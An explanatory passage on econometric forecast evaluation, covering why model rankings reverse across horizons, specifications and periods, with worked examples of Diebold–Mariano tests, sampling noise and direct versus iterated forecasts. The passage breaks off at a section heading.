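# Why forecast accuracy rankings change with the horizon and the specification in small economic samples

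## How forecasting models are ranked at different horizons

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. Central banks and finance ministries use it to choose among models of output, inflation and unemployment, and academic economists use it to make the case for new methods. They usually rank models by the average size of their past errors, smallest first. In macroeconomics, these averages tend to come from few errors, because data such as GDP figures come out only once a quarter and ten years of forecasting yield just forty errors. Rankings also tend to change with the horizon (*h*), the number of quarters a forecast looks ahead. A model can rank first for next quarter's growth and sixth for growth in the quarter after that.

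### Replaying the past

Waiting for new outcomes to show which forecasting model is best could take years, so economists test the models on past data in a simulated out-of-sample comparison. They choose a past date, fit each model only to the data up to that date, forecast the quarters that followed, and check the forecasts against the actual outcomes.

Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, set out the usual notation. The economist first fits the model on an estimation sample of R quarters. The later quarters form the evaluation sample, which yields P forecast errors. If the data begin in the second quarter of 1961 (1961Q2) and the first target is 2007Q2, the estimation sample holds 184 quarters. At the end of 2007Q1, the economist forecasts 2007Q2 (h = 1), 2007Q3 (h = 2) and 2008Q1 (h = 4). A quarter later, the economist forecasts 2007Q3, 2007Q4 and 2008Q2, and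 so on to the end of the data. Each horizon has its own set of errors, and the longer horizons have slightly fewer. An evaluation sample that allows 40 forecasts one quarter ahead allows only 37 four quarters ahead, because the last three outcomes fall after the data end.

Researchers have to judge how to split the sample between R quarters for estimating the model and P quarters for evaluating its forecasts. A larger R gives better estimates of the model's coefficients and probably better forecasts, but it leaves fewer quarters for testing how accurate those forecasts are.

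As the starting point moves forward, the economist also has to decide what to do with the oldest data. An expanding window, which Clark and McCracken call the recursive scheme, keeps everything from 1961 onwards, so the sample grows with each step. A rolling window keeps the number of quarters fixed at R, dropping the oldest quarter as each new one arrives. Rolling estimates adapt sooner to a changing economy, but they vary more because they use fewer observations. The terms can confuse readers because some forecasters call the whole replay a "rolling origin", whichever window they use. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses the term this way with an expanding window.

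Economists score forecasts with a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each error. The most common penalty is the square of the error. The average of the squares is the mean squared error (MSE), and its square root (RMSE) is in the units of the forecast, here percentage points of growth. Both tend to be larger in turbulent periods, so economists usually divide a model's RMSE by that of a simple benchmark, such as a forecast of no change or an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. An RMSE ratio below 1 means the model beat the benchmark. A ratio of 0.84, for instance, squares to 0.71, so the model's average squared error was about 29 percent lower. The benchmark's errors also change with the horizon, so the ratio can rise between h = 1 and h = 2 because the model's RMSE grew by a larger percentage than the benchmark's.

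Economists can forecast more than one quarter ahead in two ways. An iterated forecast uses a single one-quarter equation repeatedly. If growth next quarter equals *a* plus *b* times growth now, then putting that forecast back into the same equation gives, for two quarters ahead, *a*(1 + *b*) plus *b*² times growth now. For a direct forecast, the economist fits a separate equation, with its own coefficients, that links growth now to growth two quarters later. The two methods give the same forecast one quarter ahead but differ at longer horizons. With direct forecasts, what is called the same model has different coefficients at h = 1 and h = 4, and one set may forecast better than the other.

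A specification is the choice of predictors, number of lags (past values), data transformations and estimation window.

### Surveys, labels and revisions

Many studies compare models with human forecasters. For the United States, the human forecasts usually come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which dates from 1968, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran it jointly until 1990, when the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over. Its panelists forecast as part of their jobs. They receive the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of past GDP and have about ten days to reply, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The euro area has a similar survey, and the ECB (2026) published the latest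 round on 30 October.

The same quarter can be labelled h = 0 in one source and h = 1 in another, so it helps to check how each source counts horizons before comparing them. SPF panelists forecast a quarter that is already under way, and economists who use the survey count that quarter as h = 0. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters put annualised growth at 2.5 percent for the quarter then in progress and 2.3 percent for the next, and their quarterly forecasts ran to 2027Q3, which is h = 4. An economist whose model uses data through the second quarter would instead describe the third quarter as one step ahead, or h = 1.

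A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on which version of the data it is compared with. Statistical agencies revise GDP after its first release, and economists call each version of a series a vintage. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper on software for comparing forecasts, repeat an earlier evaluation of the SPF's growth forecasts for 1985 to 2007. The same current-quarter forecasts have an RMSE of 1.40 percentage points against the first release of GDP and 1.69 against the figures available one quarter later. The ratio of their RMSE to that of a no-change forecast rises from 0.68 to 0.78.

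The choice between direct and iterated forecasts affects the results of the same exercise. With first-release data, the survey's ratio for the current quarter is 0.81 against either kind of autoregression, because the two are identical at that horizon. At h = 4, the ratio is 0.98 against the iterated version and 0.95 against the direct one.

### Forecasting US growth from 2007 to 2019

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) shows how much a ranking can shift. It proposes a new forecasting method and compares it with established methods and the SPF on six US series, including GDP growth. The training data begin in 1961Q2. The pre-pandemic evaluation covers 2007Q2 to 2019Q4 (51 quarters), with an expanding window and a separate direct model for each of three horizons. Goulet Coulombe refits the models every eight quarters. All the statistical methods except the plain autoregression use a large public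 database of quarterly indicators. He delays 37 slowly published series by a quarter so that the models use only information a forecaster could realistically have had.

The table gives his RMSE ratios for GDP growth. The benchmark, an autoregression on the last four quarters, has a ratio of 1 by construction. Bold marks the lowest ratio at each horizon.

| Forecaster | How it works | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
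|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented autoregression | Adds to the benchmark a few composite indices that summarise the large database | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Ridge regression | Linear regression on all the predictors, with a penalty that keeps coefficients small | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Kernel ridge regression | Ridge regression extended to curved relationships | **0.84** | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | Average of 500 decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data | 0.93 | **0.93** | 1.00 |
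| LightGBM | Decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| LGB+ | LightGBM with a choice at each step between a tree and a one-variable linear term | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| LGB+, alternating version | Trees and linear terms in a fixed rotation | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Neural network | Three hidden layers of 400 units | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
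| TabPFN | Large neural network that its makers trained in advance on millions of artificial data tables | 0.90 | 0.99 | **0.92** |
| SPF | Median of the professional forecasters | 0.90 | **0.93** | 0.93 |

Kernel ridge regression is clearly the most accurate at one quarter. At two quarters, random forest and the SPF tie for first, and kernel ridge regression falls to sixth of ten, behind both the four-lag autoregression and plain LightGBM, which ranked last at one quarter. At four quarters, TabPFN leads, kernel ridge regression rises to third, and random forest no longer beats the benchmark. Only the SPF, TabPFN and ordinary ridge regression beat the benchmark at all three horizons.

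At one quarter, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.05, but at four quarters the top four are within 0.03 of one another, so a small change in any of their errors could reorder them. The rankings also change with the error measure. When Goulet Coulombe scores the same forecasts by mean absolute error, which penalizes large misses less heavily than squared error does, ridge regression narrowly beats kernel ridge regression at one quarter (0.88 to 0.89), and the SPF leads alone at both longer horizons.

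### Reversals across horizons, specifications and periods

A rank reversal occurs when the model with the lower average loss in one comparison has the higher average loss in another. The table contains many reversals across horizons. For example, kernel ridge regression ranks ahead of random forest at one quarter, behind it at two, and ahead again at four. These comparisons use the same method and period and differ only in the forecast horizon.

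The ranking of two models can reverse when the specification changes, even if the horizon stays the same. At two quarters, the plain autoregression has a ratio of 1.00 and beats kernel ridge regression, which has a ratio of 1.04. Adding the composite indices to the autoregression's predictors raises its ratio to 1.43, which puts it far behind kernel ridge regression. An economist who had tried only the larger version would have reported the opposite ranking.

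Rankings can reverse between periods even when the horizon and specification stay the same and only the evaluation sample changes. For example, kernel ridge regression's ratio at the one-quarter horizon rises from 0.84 before the pandemic to 1.11 in 2022Q1 to 2025Q1.

The effects of the horizon, the predictors and the dates on a model's ranking are often hard to separate in practice. With direct forecasts, the coefficients change with the horizon, and the settings may change too if the economist tunes each model by cross-validation (trying settings on held-back parts of the training data). Two papers that disagree about the best model may well differ in horizon, predictors and dates.

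### The loss differential and the Diebold–Mariano test

To compare two models, economists subtract model B's loss from model A's for each target quarter. The result is the loss differential, *d*, and a positive value favours B. For example, if growth turns out to be 2 percent when A forecast 3 percent and B forecast 2.5 percent, the squared errors are 1 and 0.25, so *d* is 0.75. With squared-error loss, the average of *d* is the difference between the two models' MSEs, so their ranking reverses when that average changes sign.

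An average of a few dozen erratic numbers will hardly ever be exactly zero, even if the models are equally good. The Diebold–Mariano (DM) test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, measures the average against its own standard error:

DM = (average of *d*) ÷ √(V ÷ P)

In the usual large-sample version of the test, the economist rejects the hypothesis of a zero expected differential at the 5 percent level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. V is the long-run variance of *d*, which equals the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between *d* and its earlier values. If the differentials are uncorrelated across quarters, those covariances are zero and V is the ordinary variance.

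Those covariances matter more as the horizon lengthens. A forecast of 2008Q4 from the end of 2007 and a forecast of 2009Q1 from one quarter later both miss any surprises in the last three quarters of 2008, so their errors tend to be correlated. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, a companion paper to *LGB+*, notes that this overlap makes the effective sample smaller than the nominal one. Suppose neighbouring differentials have a correlation of 0.5 and more distant ones have none. V is then double the ordinary variance, and 51 quarters give about as much information about the average differential as 25 or 26 independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. For kernel ridge regression against the benchmark, Goulet Coulombe reports a correlation between neighbouring quarters of 0.15 at h = 1, 0.49 at h = 2 and 0.52 at h = 4.

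With the benchmark as A and kernel ridge regression as B, the DM statistic is 1.41 at one quarter and −0.77 at two. The SPF's statistic at one quarter is 1.56, higher than that of kernel ridge regression, although its average squared error is only 19 percent below the benchmark's, compared with 29 percent for kernel ridge regression. The SPF's statistic is higher because its advantage over the benchmark varied less, which made the standard error smaller. RMSE and the DM statistic can therefore rank forecasts differently even at a single horizon.

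The size of such a test is how often it rejects when the models are equally accurate, which should be 5 percent of the time for a 5 percent test. Its power is how often it rejects when their accuracy differs. In short samples, economists can estimate V only roughly, and the basic test tends to reject too often. Fixed-smoothing inference, which Shin and Schor implement, uses critical values that allow for the error in estimating V.

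Two models are nested if setting some coefficients of the larger to zero gives the smaller. For example, dropping the composite indices from the factor-augmented autoregression leaves the benchmark. Clark and McCracken distinguish two easily confused questions about nested models. The first is whether the true values of the extra coefficients differ from zero, so that the larger model would forecast better given unlimited data. The second is whether the larger model forecasts better when the economist has to estimate those coefficients from the available sample. The answers can differ because imprecise estimates may reduce accuracy more than the extra predictors improve it.

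### Four explanations

Economists can explain rank reversals in four ways. First, they may be due to chance, because average losses over a few dozen quarters are so noisy that equally accurate models will change rank from one horizon to the next. Second, the models' relative accuracy may really differ by horizon, because the information and functional form that help forecast next quarter's growth are not those that help forecast growth a year away. Third, a few unusual quarters, such as those of a deep recession, may produce errors so large that they determine the whole ranking, with different results at each horizon. Fourth, the reversals may come from researchers' choices of predictors, windows, benchmarks, data vintages and loss functions, and of which results to report, since these can change which model ranks first.

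## The case that rank reversals are mostly chance

Suppose model B is slightly more accurate than model A at every horizon. An economist who compares them over 40 quarters will still sometimes find A ahead, because a few lucky quarters can outweigh a small difference in true accuracy. If that happens at one horizon and not at another, the ranking reverses even though B is better at both. On this view, economists should expect reversals often, because the differences between serious forecasting models are usually small compared with the noise in a few dozen quarters.

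### How often the worse model ranks first

Let μ be the mean of the loss differential *d* and σ its standard deviation. Since *d* is A's loss minus B's and B is the better model, μ is positive. If *d* is uncorrelated from quarter to quarter, its average over P quarters has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√P, and its distribution is roughly normal. The worse model ranks first when the average falls below zero. The probability of that is approximately

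Φ(−√P·μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

To put numbers into the formula, assume that both models' errors are normal with mean zero, that their variances are *a* for A and *b* for B, and that their correlation is ρ. Then μ is *a* − *b*. The square of A's error has variance 2*a*², the square of B's has variance 2*b*², and the covariance between the two squares is 2ρ²*ab*. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, so

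variance of *d* = 2*a*² + 2*b*² − 4ρ²*ab*

If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9, B's average squared error is 10 percent lower than A's, an RMSE ratio of about 0.95. The variance of *d* is 2 + 1.62 − 2.916 = 0.704, and its standard deviation is 0.84, more than eight times its mean of 0.1. Over 40 quarters, √P·μ/σ is 0.75, so A, the worse model, ranks first about 23 percent of the time.

The same quantities determine how many quarters of forecasts an economist would need for a reliable answer. For a two-sided 5 percent test to detect the difference 80 percent of the time, √P·μ/σ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, where 1.96 is the test's cutoff and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Solving for P gives 7.85σ²/μ², or about 550 quarters. That is almost 138 years of data, and the SPF has so far produced fewer than 240 quarterly surveys.

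The correlation between the two models' errors matters a great deal. A recession that neither model predicted adds a large squared error to both, and most of it cancels when the economist subtracts one model's squared error from the other's. In the table, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9 throughout, and only the correlation changes.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Standard deviation of *d* | Chance of a wrong ranking, P = 40 | Quarters needed for 80 percent power |
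|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 37% | 2,840 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 32% | 1,460 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 23% | 550 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 2% | 72 |

High correlations are common in practice. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of a time-series model of US stock prices and those of a constant-growth forecast. The correlation was 0.99 for two models of the wheat market, one using Chicago prices and the other Kansas City prices. But models that similar will usually have similar accuracy, and a smaller μ offsets some of the benefit of a smaller σ.

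Ashley also simulated a million pairs of error series for each of many combinations of sample size and correlation. The two models were equally accurate in every case, and he recorded the ratio of their squared errors that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time. With 40 observations and no correlation over time, that threshold is 1.70 if the two models' errors are unrelated, 1.59 if their correlation is 0.5 and 1.27 if it is 0.9. The true ratio in the example above is 1.11, well within what chance produces. Even with 160 observations, the threshold is 1.12 when the correlation is 0.9.

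He concluded that a 20 percent reduction in average squared error typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant. Consistent with this, the time-series model's average squared error in the stock price forecasts was 8 percent below that of the constant-growth forecast over 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998, but the difference was not significant even at the 10 percent level. According to *Non-nested Model Selection/Validation*, past studies typically set aside only 5 to 20 periods for evaluation.

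A larger true gap makes a wrong ranking much less likely. If *b* is 0.8 instead of 0.9, with ρ still at 0.9, the chance of a wrong ranking over 40 quarters falls from 23 to 6 percent, and the sample needed for 80 percent power falls to about 135 quarters.

### Overlapping errors at longer horizons

These calculations assume that each quarter brings fresh information about which model is better, but at longer horizons it brings less because the forecast periods overlap. If the error in a forecast of total growth over the next three quarters is the sum of three independent quarterly surprises of equal variance, forecasts made one quarter apart share two surprises, and their errors have a correlation of 2/3. Forecasts made two quarters apart share one surprise, which gives a correlation of 1/3. Forecasts made three or more quarters apart share none, so their errors are uncorrelated.

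The loss differential depends on squared errors, and for normal errors with mean zero, the correlation between squares is the square of the original correlation. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) uses the same result to work out how much information a correlated series holds about its own variance. Here the correlations become 4/9 and 1/9. If both models' errors follow this pattern, *d* has these correlations too, and its long-run variance is

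1 + 2 × (4/9 + 1/9) = 2.11

times its ordinary variance. Dividing 40 by 2.11 gives 19, which Zięba, in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, calls the effective number of observations. Ten years of three-quarter forecasts thus carry about as much information on the average differential as 19 unrelated quarters would. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9 as before, the chance of a wrong ranking rises from 23 to about 30 percent, and the sample needed for 80 percent power rises from about 550 quarters to almost 1,170.

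Ashley's simulations support the same conclusion. When he built each error from the current shock and the two before it, with a correlation of 0.9 between the models, the 5 percent threshold for 40 observations rose from 1.26 to as much as 1.41.

Overlap matters less when the target is growth in a single future quarter and each surprise affects only that quarter's growth. But many surprises last longer. Shin and Schor point out that poorly specified models and errors in estimating their coefficients can make the differentials *d* correlated over more quarters than the forecasts share.

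Simple benchmarks can make differences in accuracy harder to detect. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) compares an autoregression for euro area inflation with two naive forecasts, a constant 2 percent and a rolling average. The naive forecasts can miss in the same direction for long stretches, so the loss differentials are strongly correlated over time. At short horizons the autoregression was more accurate, but the Diebold-Mariano (DM) test failed to reject equal accuracy. A good forecast may therefore be harder to distinguish from a poor benchmark than from a close competitor.

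### Three horizons at once

Economists rarely look at just one horizon, and each extra one is another opportunity for a wrong ranking. Suppose the worse model has a 23 percent chance of ranking first at each of three horizons, as in the earlier case without overlap. If the results are perfectly correlated across horizons, the worse model wins at all three or at none, so the chance of at least one wrong ranking stays at 23 percent. If they are independent, all three rankings are right with probability 0.77 cubed, or about 46 percent, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 54 percent.

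Real cases usually fall between these limits, because some of the same events cause forecast errors at different horizons. Quaedvlieg (2019) also observes in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* that sampling error can make even the true model look less accurate than a competitor at some horizons.

How often chance produces a reversal depends on how closely the results at different horizons are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the worse model would lead at all three horizons 23 percent of the time, and the ranking would be wrong but consistent. If they were independent, the rankings would disagree across the three horizons about 52 percent of the time, or 75 percent if the two models were equally accurate. Chance is therefore a better explanation of reversals between distant horizons, whose results are less closely related, than between neighbouring ones. Agreement across horizons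 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the same lucky quarters may have helped one model at all of them.

### Fat-tailed errors

Economic forecast errors often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so very large misses are more common, and squaring gives them more weight. A normal error with variance *a* has a squared error with variance 2*a*². If the error has the same variance but follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed alternative, the variance of its square is 8*a*².

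The effect on the ranking depends on how the large errors arise. Suppose some quarters are more turbulent, so that both models' errors grow by the same proportion, and the errors have the t distribution just described. In the main example, the variance of *d* then roughly triples, and the formula gives a 33 percent chance of a wrong ranking over 40 quarters. This figure is somewhat too high, because most samples of 40 contain none of the very largest errors that push up the variance. A more careful calculation gives about 29 percent, compared with 23 percent for normal errors.

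Ashley's results show that fat tails do not always matter. With 40 observations, switching from normal to t-distributed shocks raised his threshold from 1.70 to 2.23 when the errors were unrelated, but left it at 1.27 when their correlation was 0.9. This is because the loss differential equals the gap between the two errors multiplied by their sum. In his simulations, the shock that the models share is independent of the shock that separates them, so a huge common miss seldom coincides with a huge gap. In a turbulent quarter, however, the common miss and the gap tend to be large together.

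Extreme outcomes can make the worse model's lead look significant. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) simulates comparisons of forecasts of extreme financial losses and finds that tests on short samples have little power and reject in favour of the wrong model often enough to matter.

### Luck among professional forecasters

Surveys of forecasters can be used to check how much of a ranking could arise by chance. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied 309 people who forecast US output and inflation for the SPF between 1968 and 2009. They divided each person's squared error by the average for that quarter, so that nobody was penalized for forecasting in a turbulent period, and then averaged the results into a score for each person. They then shuffled the errors at random among the people who had forecast in the same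 quarter and recalculated every score, repeating this 1,000 times.

The best real scores were mostly no better than the best shuffled ones. For output in the current quarter, the forecaster who did better than 95 percent of the others scored 0.249, meaning squared errors about a quarter of the average. In 90 percent of the shuffles, the forecaster at that rank scored between 0.156 and 0.326. Some of the top scorers had answered only a few surveys and been lucky. Among people with at least ten forecasts, a small group did far worse than chance would predict. D'Agostino and his colleagues found that the remaining scores closely matched the shuffled ones after they removed the worst-scoring fifth, and concluded that most participants had roughly equal ability.

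Removing forecasters because of their scores favours the paper's conclusion, since it narrows the real spread and makes a match with random shuffling more likely. The shuffling also treats each quarter separately, although a forecaster's errors may be correlated from one quarter to the next.

Later studies that allow for such correlation disagree. Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, applied an adapted version of the test to the euro area survey from 1999 to 2018. Some forecasters at first appeared unusually good or bad, but once he allowed for the correlation that overlapping horizons create, the best were no longer significantly better than the rest. For the United States, Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, allowed for correlation both over time and between forecasters, and found convincing evidence that some forecasters are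 better than others. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, also found systematic differences in the euro area survey, and forecasters who were relatively accurate for one variable or horizon tended to be so for others.

The claim that all forecasters are equally able therefore looks too strong, at least for the United States. But if the differences in ability are small, forecasters can still change places in the rankings by luck.

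### Telling chance from a real reversal

The formula gives the probability of a wrong ranking when the true gap is known. An economist who has just seen a reversal needs the probability that it was due to chance, which also depends on how common real reversals are.

Suppose that B is truly better at two horizons by the margin in the main example and that the results at the two are independent. The observed rankings will disagree about 35 percent of the time. If A is instead truly better at one horizon and B at the other, by the same margin, they will disagree about 65 percent of the time. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would, after seeing a reversal, put the probability that it is real at about 65 percent and the probability that it is due to chance at about 35 percent.

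New data can separate the two explanations more clearly. In another 40 quarters, a reversal in the same direction would appear about 17 percent of the time if B were better at both horizons, and about 60 percent of the time if the reversal were real. Two such repetitions would multiply the odds in favour of a real reversal by about 12. Collecting 40 more quarters takes ten years. Data from other countries offer a faster check, but they are less independent because a global recession affects many countries' forecasts at once. If the reversal fails to recur, that is weaker evidence that it was chance, since the economy may have changed in the meantime.

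The size of the accuracy gap matters as well. Shin and Schor compare the SPF with a forecast of no change in three separate ten-year periods between 1987 and 2016. The SPF was more accurate in all three, at every horizon from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. The no-change forecast is so much worse that 40 quarters were enough to rank the two correctly each time.

The survey's advantage over an autoregression is much less secure. For 1985 to 2007, the ratio of the survey's RMSE to the autoregression's was 0.81 for the current quarter but 0.99 three quarters ahead. If those were the true ratios and the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the chance of a wrong ranking over 40 quarters would be under 1 percent for the current quarter and more than 40 percent three quarters ahead, even before allowing for overlap. Chance is therefore a very good explanation for a reversal three quarters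 ahead, but a poor one for the current quarter.

Chance also favours the simpler model when one model is nested in the other. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that estimating extra coefficients adds error, so the simpler model tends to forecast better out of sample unless the larger one is truly better. The larger model's probability of winning by luck is therefore well below one half, and its wins deserve more weight than the simpler model's.

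In the US growth comparison, kernel ridge regression was more accurate than the four-lag autoregression one quarter ahead and less accurate two quarters ahead. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily account for the reversal. But the results are also compatible with the method truly improving forecasts at one quarter and worsening them at two.

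## The case that different models really are better at different horizons

A model can truly be more accurate than its rival one quarter ahead and less accurate two quarters ahead. This can happen even with unlimited data, if both models are wrong and their flaws matter at different horizons. Short samples add a second cause, because error in a model's estimated coefficients can outweigh the benefit of its predictors at some horizons but not at others.

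### Two simple forecasts that trade places

Suppose a series tends to return to its long-run mean. Each quarter it keeps a fraction φ of the previous quarter's distance from the mean, and a random shock moves it up or down. Economists call this a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). The series has variance s², and values *h* quarters apart have a correlation of φ^h.

Now compare two crude forecasts of it. One is the long-run mean, whose average squared error is s² at every horizon. The other is no change from the current value. Its error is the difference between two values of the series, each with variance s² and with a covariance of φ^h·s², so its average squared error is

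s² + s² − 2φ^h·s² = 2s²(1 − φ^h)

The table gives the results for φ = 0.75, as multiples of s². The last column is for a forecaster who knows the true equation and predicts that a fraction φ^h of the current distance from the mean will remain. This forecast has an average squared error of s²(1 − φ^(2h)).

| Quarters ahead | No change | Long-run mean | True equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
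| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The no-change forecast is more accurate at one and two quarters and less accurate from three quarters on. These are expected values, so the reversal isn't due to luck. The ranking reverses once φ^h falls below one half, so the horizon at which this happens depends on the series. With φ = 0.9, the no-change forecast stays more accurate for six quarters, while with φ = 0.4 it is less accurate from the first quarter.

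The true equation is more accurate than both the no-change forecast and the long-run mean at every horizon, so with unlimited data, rankings can reverse only between two flawed models. The no-change forecast leaves out the variable's tendency to return to its mean, which matters little over one quarter but a great deal over four. Leaving out the current value, as the long-run mean does, is a serious mistake only at short horizons. Every model economists use is flawed to some degree, so such reversals should be common.

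The results for professional forecasters fit this pattern. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) found that the survey easily beat a no-change forecast of output growth. Stark attributes this to the low persistence of quarterly growth rates. For the ten-year Treasury yield, which is far more persistent, the no-change forecast did as well as the survey at the longest horizons.

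### The cost of extra predictors

Each extra coefficient in an ordinary linear regression estimated on R quarters adds about 1/R of the error variance to the expected squared forecast error. Four extra predictors estimated on 80 quarters therefore add about 4/80, or 5 percent, of the error variance.

The extra predictors improve forecasts only if they reduce the error by more than estimating their coefficients increases it. Suppose that with known coefficients they would remove 10 percent of the smaller model's error variance at one quarter, 5 percent at two and 2 percent at three. With estimated coefficients, the ratio of the larger model's MSE to the smaller one's is (1 − 0.10) × 1.05 = 0.945 at one quarter, 0.998 at two and 1.029 at three. The larger model is therefore more accurate at one quarter, about equally accurate at two and less accurate at three, although its predictors contain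 useful information at all three horizons.

The horizon of the reversal depends on the length of the estimation sample:

| Estimation sample (R) | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead | 3 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 quarters | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 80 quarters | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 200 quarters | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The horizon at which the ranking reverses also depends on the specification. If only two of the four predictors carry the information, dropping the other two halves the error added by estimating coefficients. With 80 quarters, the ratios become 0.92, 0.97 and 1.00, so the model wins at two quarters instead of tying. Two economists who include different numbers of predictors could therefore find reversals at different horizons, and both could be right about their own models.

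The 5 percent figure is probably too low for direct forecasts at longer horizons. Their errors overlap, and if the predictors are persistent too, the overlap makes the estimated coefficients less precise. Extra predictors then add more estimation error as the horizon grows, and they usually help less. Consistent with this, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann found in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* that adding information from other series improved forecasts of many US variables, particularly at short horizons.

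### Direct and iterated forecasts

The choice between direct and iterated forecasts involves a similar trade-off. Iterated forecasts, which apply a one-quarter equation repeatedly, usually have more precisely estimated coefficients (lower variance) than direct forecasts, which fit a separate equation for each horizon. But if the one-quarter equation is wrong, repeating it compounds the error (bias).

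In the AR(1) with φ = 0.75, the direct estimate has a higher variance than the iterated one. To forecast two quarters ahead by iteration, an economist estimates the slope between neighbouring quarters and squares it. To forecast directly, the economist estimates the slope between quarters that are two apart. Both are estimates of 0.75², or 0.5625. In large samples, the variance is about 0.98/R for the iterated estimate and 1.18/R for the direct one. At four quarters, the figures are 1.25/R and 2.41/R. Estimation adds this variance times s² to the average squared error. With R = 80, the direct forecast's average squared error is therefore higher by about 0.2 percent of s² at two quarters and 1.5 percent at four.

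The result changes if the one-quarter equation is wrong. Suppose the series is really the sum of a slow-moving component and noise that lasts a single quarter. Its correlation is 0.50 between neighbouring quarters, 0.45 between quarters two apart and 0.36 between quarters four apart. An economist who iterates a one-lag equation will use a slope of 0.50² = 0.25 at two quarters and 0.50⁴ = 0.06 at four, while direct regressions will come close to the correct slopes of 0.45 and 0.36. Using slope *k* when the correct one is ρ adds (k − ρ)²s² to the average squared error. The bias therefore raises the iterated forecast's average squared error by 4 percent of s² at two quarters and 9 percent at four, which is far more than its greater precision reduces it. Collecting more data does not remove the bias, but adding lags to the one-quarter equation reduces it because the extra lags help separate the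 slow component from the noise.

### Evidence from 170 monthly series

In *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) tested the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, interest rates, prices and wages. They forecast most series from 1979 onwards, at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and re-estimated the equations every month on an expanding window. They tried equations with four lags, with twelve, and with a number they chose again each month using a statistical criterion.

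The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's MSE to the iterated forecast's. A ratio below 1 favours the direct method.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
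| Other 135 series | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

With four lags, the direct method is on average slightly more accurate than the iterated method at three and six months, but 5 percent worse at 24 months. To test whether chance could explain the direct method's lead at short horizons, Marcellino and colleagues simulated 200 artificial data sets in which the iterated equation was correct. They estimated a probability of less than 0.5 percent that the average ratio of direct to iterated error at three months would be as low as 0.99.

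However, the reversal in the overall average comes partly from the mix of series. For the price, wage and money series, the direct method with four lags wins at every horizon. For the other series, it ties at three months and then falls steadily behind. Neither group shows a clear reversal of its own, so the horizon at which the overall average crosses 1 depends on how many price series the database contains.

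The table shows both mechanisms. Among the 135 other series, the direct method's growing disadvantage is expected if the one-month equation is roughly right and precision matters more as the horizon lengthens. Marcellino and his colleagues checked this further by comparing the two halves of the evaluation period, and the direct method did slightly better in the second half, when it had more data to estimate from. The price and wage series behave more like the sum of a slow component and noise. In the eight such series where the direct method helped most, the influence of past values died away slowly, and across all the price and wage series, using twelve lags removed most of the direct method's advantage.

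Pesaran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, and direct forecasts may do better when the equation is misspecified. Quaedvlieg has since compared the two methods with tests that cover all horizons jointly.

These differences are real, but many are small. Establishing an average gap of 1 percent at the three-month horizon took 170 series and more than 20 years of monthly forecasts. An economist with one series and 40 quarters could not expect to detect it.

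### The professionals' fading advantage

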